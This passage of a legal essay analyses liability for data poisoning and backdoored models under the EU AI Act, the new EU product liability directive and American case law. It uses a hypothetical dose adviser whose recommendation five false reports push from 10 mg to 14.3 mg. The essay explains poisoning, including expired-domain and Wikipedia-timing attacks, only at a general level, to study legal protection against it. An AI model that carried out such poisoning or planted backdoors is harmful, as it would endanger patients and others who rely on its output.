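The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as whatever a maker uses to fit a system's "learnable parameters". That includes users' ratings once the maker trains on them. Retrieved web pages and an assistant's stored notes are "input data", so planting a false page for a search tool to find is not data poisoning under the Act. However, paragraph 5 also lists inputs designed to make a model err, so the maker of a high-risk system would have to consider both kinds of attack.

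Article 15(4) concerns systems that keep learning after release. Their makers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Such a loop can also preserve the effect of poisoned data, though legislators seem to have had in mind a system that learns from its own mistakes without outside interference. After five false reports, the dose adviser recommends 14.3 mg. If 100 new patients then honestly report that 10 mg suited them, the recommendation falls to 12.2 mg. But if they take the recommended 14.3 mg, notice nothing wrong and report that dose, their honest reports no longer dilute the false ones, and the recommendation stays at 14.3 mg.

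Article 55 separately requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity. It doesn't mention poisoning, although the 250-document experiment concerned the kind of training on web text that these models undergo. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in articles 15 and 55. Article 15(5) also covers attacks on pre-trained components, so a company that builds a high-risk system on somebody else's model has some responsibility for dealing with attacks on that model.

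### Whether poisoning is "reasonably foreseeable misuse"

Article 9 requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks that may arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3(13) defines this as *use* of the system that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

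A user who votes for false answers fits that definition fairly well, because she is using the system in a way its maker did not intend. Someone who publishes a false page and waits for a scraper to collect it may never have used the system. The definition's reference to other systems doesn't obviously cover this case, because it describes what may lead to the misuse, and somebody still has to use the system.

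A later EU amendment suggests that the definition of foreseeable misuse covers deliberate acts as well as carelessness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, banned some systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. In its preamble, foreseeable misuse includes getting around a maker's safeguards, which people usually do on purpose.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act as requiring makers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and to apply measures that reflect the state of the art. But a patient who takes too much of a drug because a poisoned dose adviser told her to is using the adviser as intended. Her overdose is therefore a risk of intended use, and the maker must identify it if it was reasonably foreseeable. Article 15(5) also doesn't require the poisoner to have used the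 system.

Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate information, and it allows some risk to remain if the maker judges it acceptable. A maker could therefore consider a very subtle attack, decide that no reasonable measure would stop it, and still comply.

### Why the duties don't apply yet

The Omnibus postponed these requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety rules. The National Law Review puts credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second. A lender that asked the public to rate skateboarders would therefore have to comply about eight months before the maker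 of the dose adviser.

According to the preamble of the Omnibus, the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late. Legislators had thus named data poisoning in 2024 before anyone had worked out in detail what would protect adequately against it.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin will mostly be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. This could perversely discourage the maker of the dose adviser from making it more resistant to poisoning. The adviser's recommendation changes with every report, but its design, which is to average the reports, stays the same. The maker would therefore keep the exemption by leaving the design alone, but might lose it by replacing the average with a median to resist poisoning.

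The adviser's duties could also change before 2028. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit parts of the AI Act where other product laws already provide equivalent protection, and medical devices have detailed rules of their own.

### Software as a product

A maker that breaches article 15 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of the fine goes to an injured patient. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025. The patient's best route to compensation is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules.

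Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but the old rules covered only products marketed before that date, so neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

The directive requires governments to change their national laws by 9 December 2026, and the patient will sue under those laws. If her country is late, she generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. A judge would have to interpret the existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but that may not help her if the old law clearly conflicts with it.

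The European Union's directive now expressly treats software as a product. Its preamble says this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that courts should treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. If someone had planted a backdoor in a free model before the dose adviser's maker downloaded it, the patient could sue the maker.

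The same preamble also excludes information, as distinct from software. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the foot for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed it injured her skin. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that the newspaper was not a defective product merely because its advice was wrong. The adviser's maker might argue that 14.3 mg is also just bad advice. But the adviser worked out that figure from the reports, rather than repeating somebody's mistake as the newspaper did, and the patient can point to a fault in how it calculated the figure.

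### When poisoned software is defective

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. The preamble adds that if a product can start behaving in unexpected ways because its maker designed it to learn, the maker still has to answer for any harm that results.

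The directive goes further than Abungu's rule, which would only get an injured person past the duty stage of a negligence claim. Under the directive, she doesn't have to prove carelessness. The maker also can't protect itself just by warning users that strangers supply the data, because, according to the preamble, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

She must still prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but some presumptions can help her. The court must presume that the product was defective if the maker breached a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the harm she suffered, or if the maker fails to hand over relevant evidence after she has shown that her claim is plausible. It must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if proving it would be excessively difficult and she shows that it is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as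 one source of such difficulty. The maker can rebut all these presumptions. These rules are more generous to her than *Haft*, the American motel case, which shifted the burden of proof only after the owners' carelessness had removed the evidence.

The directive does not compensate everyone harmed by poisoning. It covers individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and the loss of private data, but it does not cover a lender's bad loans. The right to compensation also normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. The limit is 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, but this extension would not help someone injured immediately by a backdoor first used 11 years after the product reached the market.

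### Defences, and the poisoner's share of the blame

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. That would have been a good defence for a system poisoned in use, and it was the weak point in Herbosch's suggestion that courts treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer can still update. The preamble mentions machine-learning algorithms.

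The maker of a poisoned system would then probably turn to the state-of-the-art defence, for which it must prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a small company can't plead that it has no research staff. If the maker still controls the product, it probably can't rely on the defect having been undiscoverable at launch, because the directive also refers to knowledge during the period of control.

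Suppose a medical advice system built on a downloaded model contains a backdoor that no existing test could find. The maker will argue that the defect was undiscoverable, while the patient will argue that everyone knew such models might contain backdoors, even if nobody could tell which ones did.

Judges in two countries accepted the patient's side of this argument under the old rules. In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the English High Court considered blood infected with hepatitis C. In both cases people in the field knew of the danger, and the judges refused the defence even though nobody could have found the flaw in the particular bottle or bag at the time. If courts apply the new directive in the same way, the defence will fail for backdoors because research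 on them has been published, even though no reliable detector exists yet. Countries may also abolish the defence for some products, or keep existing rules that exclude it. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether under the old directive.

Article 13 does not reduce the maker's liability when a defect and another person's act, such as poisoning, together cause the harm. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. Suppose the patient's damages are €900,000 and a court finds the poisoner two thirds to blame. In an American state where each defendant pays only its own share, the maker would owe her €300,000. Under article 13 it would owe the full amount, and would have to find the poisoner to recover any of it. The court can reduce her award only for her own fault, for example if she carelessly ignored a safety update.

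But she must first establish that the adviser was less safe than people could rightly expect, because Article 13 does not make every successful attack a defect.

### The dose adviser under both laws

The dose adviser is very likely a medical device because it is software that recommends treatment, and that would make it a high-risk system. Suppose five false reports raise its recommendation from 10 mg to 14.3 mg, and a patient is injured. The applicable rules depend on when the maker launched the adviser.

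| Launch | AI Act, article 15 | Claim by the patient |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | No duty unless the maker significantly changes the design from August 2028 | The 1985 rules, under which the maker can dispute that software is a product and argue that the defect arose later |
| January 2027 | The same | The new directive |
| September 2028 | Full duty from launch | The new directive, and a breach of article 15 could create a presumption that the adviser was defective |

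The patient has a strong case over the adviser launched in January 2027. People can rightly expect that five strangers can't raise everyone's dose by 43%. The maker controlled the training, so it can't argue that the defect arose after launch. The state-of-the-art defence also fails, because statisticians have known for well over a century that extreme values distort an average. She may not need the AI Act to get a presumption, because EU medical device law already requires makers of such software to manage information security.

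The new directive may also apply to the adviser launched in November 2026. The preamble treats a product as newly marketed if continuous learning substantially modifies it. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment. A jump to 14.3 mg might qualify. A maker that had never considered poisoning would then be more likely to face the stricter law than one that had included it in its risk assessment.

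Suppose the maker had used a median, screened the reports and kept good logs, but an attacker slowly corrupted the figures for the over-80s with believable reports. The maker may well have complied with article 15, since its measures were appropriate to the risk. Compliance doesn't protect it from a claim by the patient, who only has to show that the product was less safe than people could expect. The directive excuses a defect that the law made unavoidable, but no law obliged the maker to learn from anonymous reports.

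### American courts and legislatures

The United States has no general counterpart to article 15(5), and its courts still differ on whether software is a product. The most important recent ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. The company argued that the app was a service, but a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claims. The judge held that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations.

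That distinction resembles the European one between software and information. An American patient should therefore complain that the symptom checker's design let any stranger alter its advice, not just that the advice was wrong.

The judge also found that the defendants had a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She did not ask whether they could have predicted these particular conversations. She also allowed claims to continue against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component of the app. On that reasoning, a company that supplies a poisoned model to others might be liable for the finished product.

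Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the decision as extending to AI an approach that courts had developed for social media. But the court ruled before any trial, and the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle. The law professor Eric Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might give claimants false hope. Character.AI also had no hostile outsider to blame, whereas the maker of a poisoned symptom checker could still argue that the poisoner's intervening act relieved it of liability.

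Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument that nobody can predict what such a system will do on its own. But the statute expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability, causation and other people's fault, so a designer can still argue that a poisoner was to blame.

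Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and give people injured by them a right to sue under federal law. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

### Official guidance

American and British agencies have published a good deal of advice on poisoning, all of it voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state in a footnote that their taxonomy "does not establish any legal standard" and provides no legal defence. They also deliberately do not address how an organisation should decide whether to build or use a system given the attacks they describe.

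A judge may still admit the taxonomy, like any other technical publication, as evidence of what designers could have known, and it would help both sides. Vassilev and colleagues say that designers can usually detect general degradation by monitoring ordinary performance measures, so a company that didn't monitor them would be hard to excuse. But they call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for attacks on one subgroup, such as the dose adviser's patients over 80, so a company that missed such an attack could quote the government's scientists in its defence.

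In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and several foreign partners issued more practical advice on securing the data behind AI systems. They describe the attacks that Carlini and colleagues had studied, which use expired web addresses and well-timed Wikipedia edits, and recommend recording where data came from and using digital fingerprints and signatures to detect changes. These precautions are cheap enough that a jury might ask why a company had skipped them, but they would do little against someone who types false ratings into the company's own form.

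The UK government's January 2025 code of practice for the cyber security of AI asks developers to consider poisoning when they assess threats. It also says that developers who train on public data should document how they got it and where it came from, since they will probably discover any poison only after training, "if at all". This standard is modest, because a company could meet it in full and still sell a poisoned model.

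### Whether naming poisoning makes it foreseeable

The patient's lawyer could argue that no designer can call data poisoning unforeseeable, because a European statute, an American taxonomy and a British code all describe it.

That seems right about the general danger. A company that sells a high-risk system in Europe has to read article 15, and could hardly tell a court that it had never heard of an attack listed there. The postponement to 2027 and 2028 doesn't change this, because a company can know about a danger before it has a legal duty to prevent it. The maker of an entertainment chatbot can't plead ignorance either, even though article 15 doesn't apply to the chatbot.

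But statutes name dangers in very broad terms, so listing a danger does not make every example of it foreseeable. The list in article 15(5) ends with "model flaws", which would otherwise make every failure of every model foreseeable. In a negligence case, the jury still has to decide which attacks a reasonable precaution would have stopped.

The Tylenol litigation shows how a court treated a danger that American law had already recognised. After the first cyanide deaths in 1982, federal regulators required tamper-resistant packaging for medicines like Tylenol, so nobody could still claim that tampering was unheard of. Yet in *Elsroth* the court held that Johnson & Johnson, which had followed the packaging rules, had no duty to do more. The rules set out which precautions manufacturers had to take, and they also gave a company that took them a defence.

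A company that ignored such rules would be in a weaker position in court, because many American states treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. The judge in *Garcia* let one such claim proceed, based on a Florida law that protects children online. A patient in Florida couldn't use article 15 this way, because it regulates systems sold or used in Europe, but she could cite it as evidence that the danger was well known.

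To support a claim, a breach must also have caused an injury. If the dose adviser had no protection against poisoning and nobody attacked it, regulators could fine the maker once article 15 applied, but no patient would have a claim. If a patient took too much because she misread the screen, the missing protection would not have caused her injury. The directive's presumption of a defect doesn't remove this requirement. A court also presumes the causal link if the harm is typical of the defect, but the maker can rebut that by using logs to show that nobody had tampered with the reports.

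The argument from naming is strongest under the European directive, where the maker's state of mind hardly matters. If courts follow the decisions on the bottle and the blood, general knowledge that outsiders poison models will defeat the state-of-the-art defence, even when no one could have found the particular attack. Under American negligence law, the same knowledge only lets the patient ask a jury what the company should have done about it.
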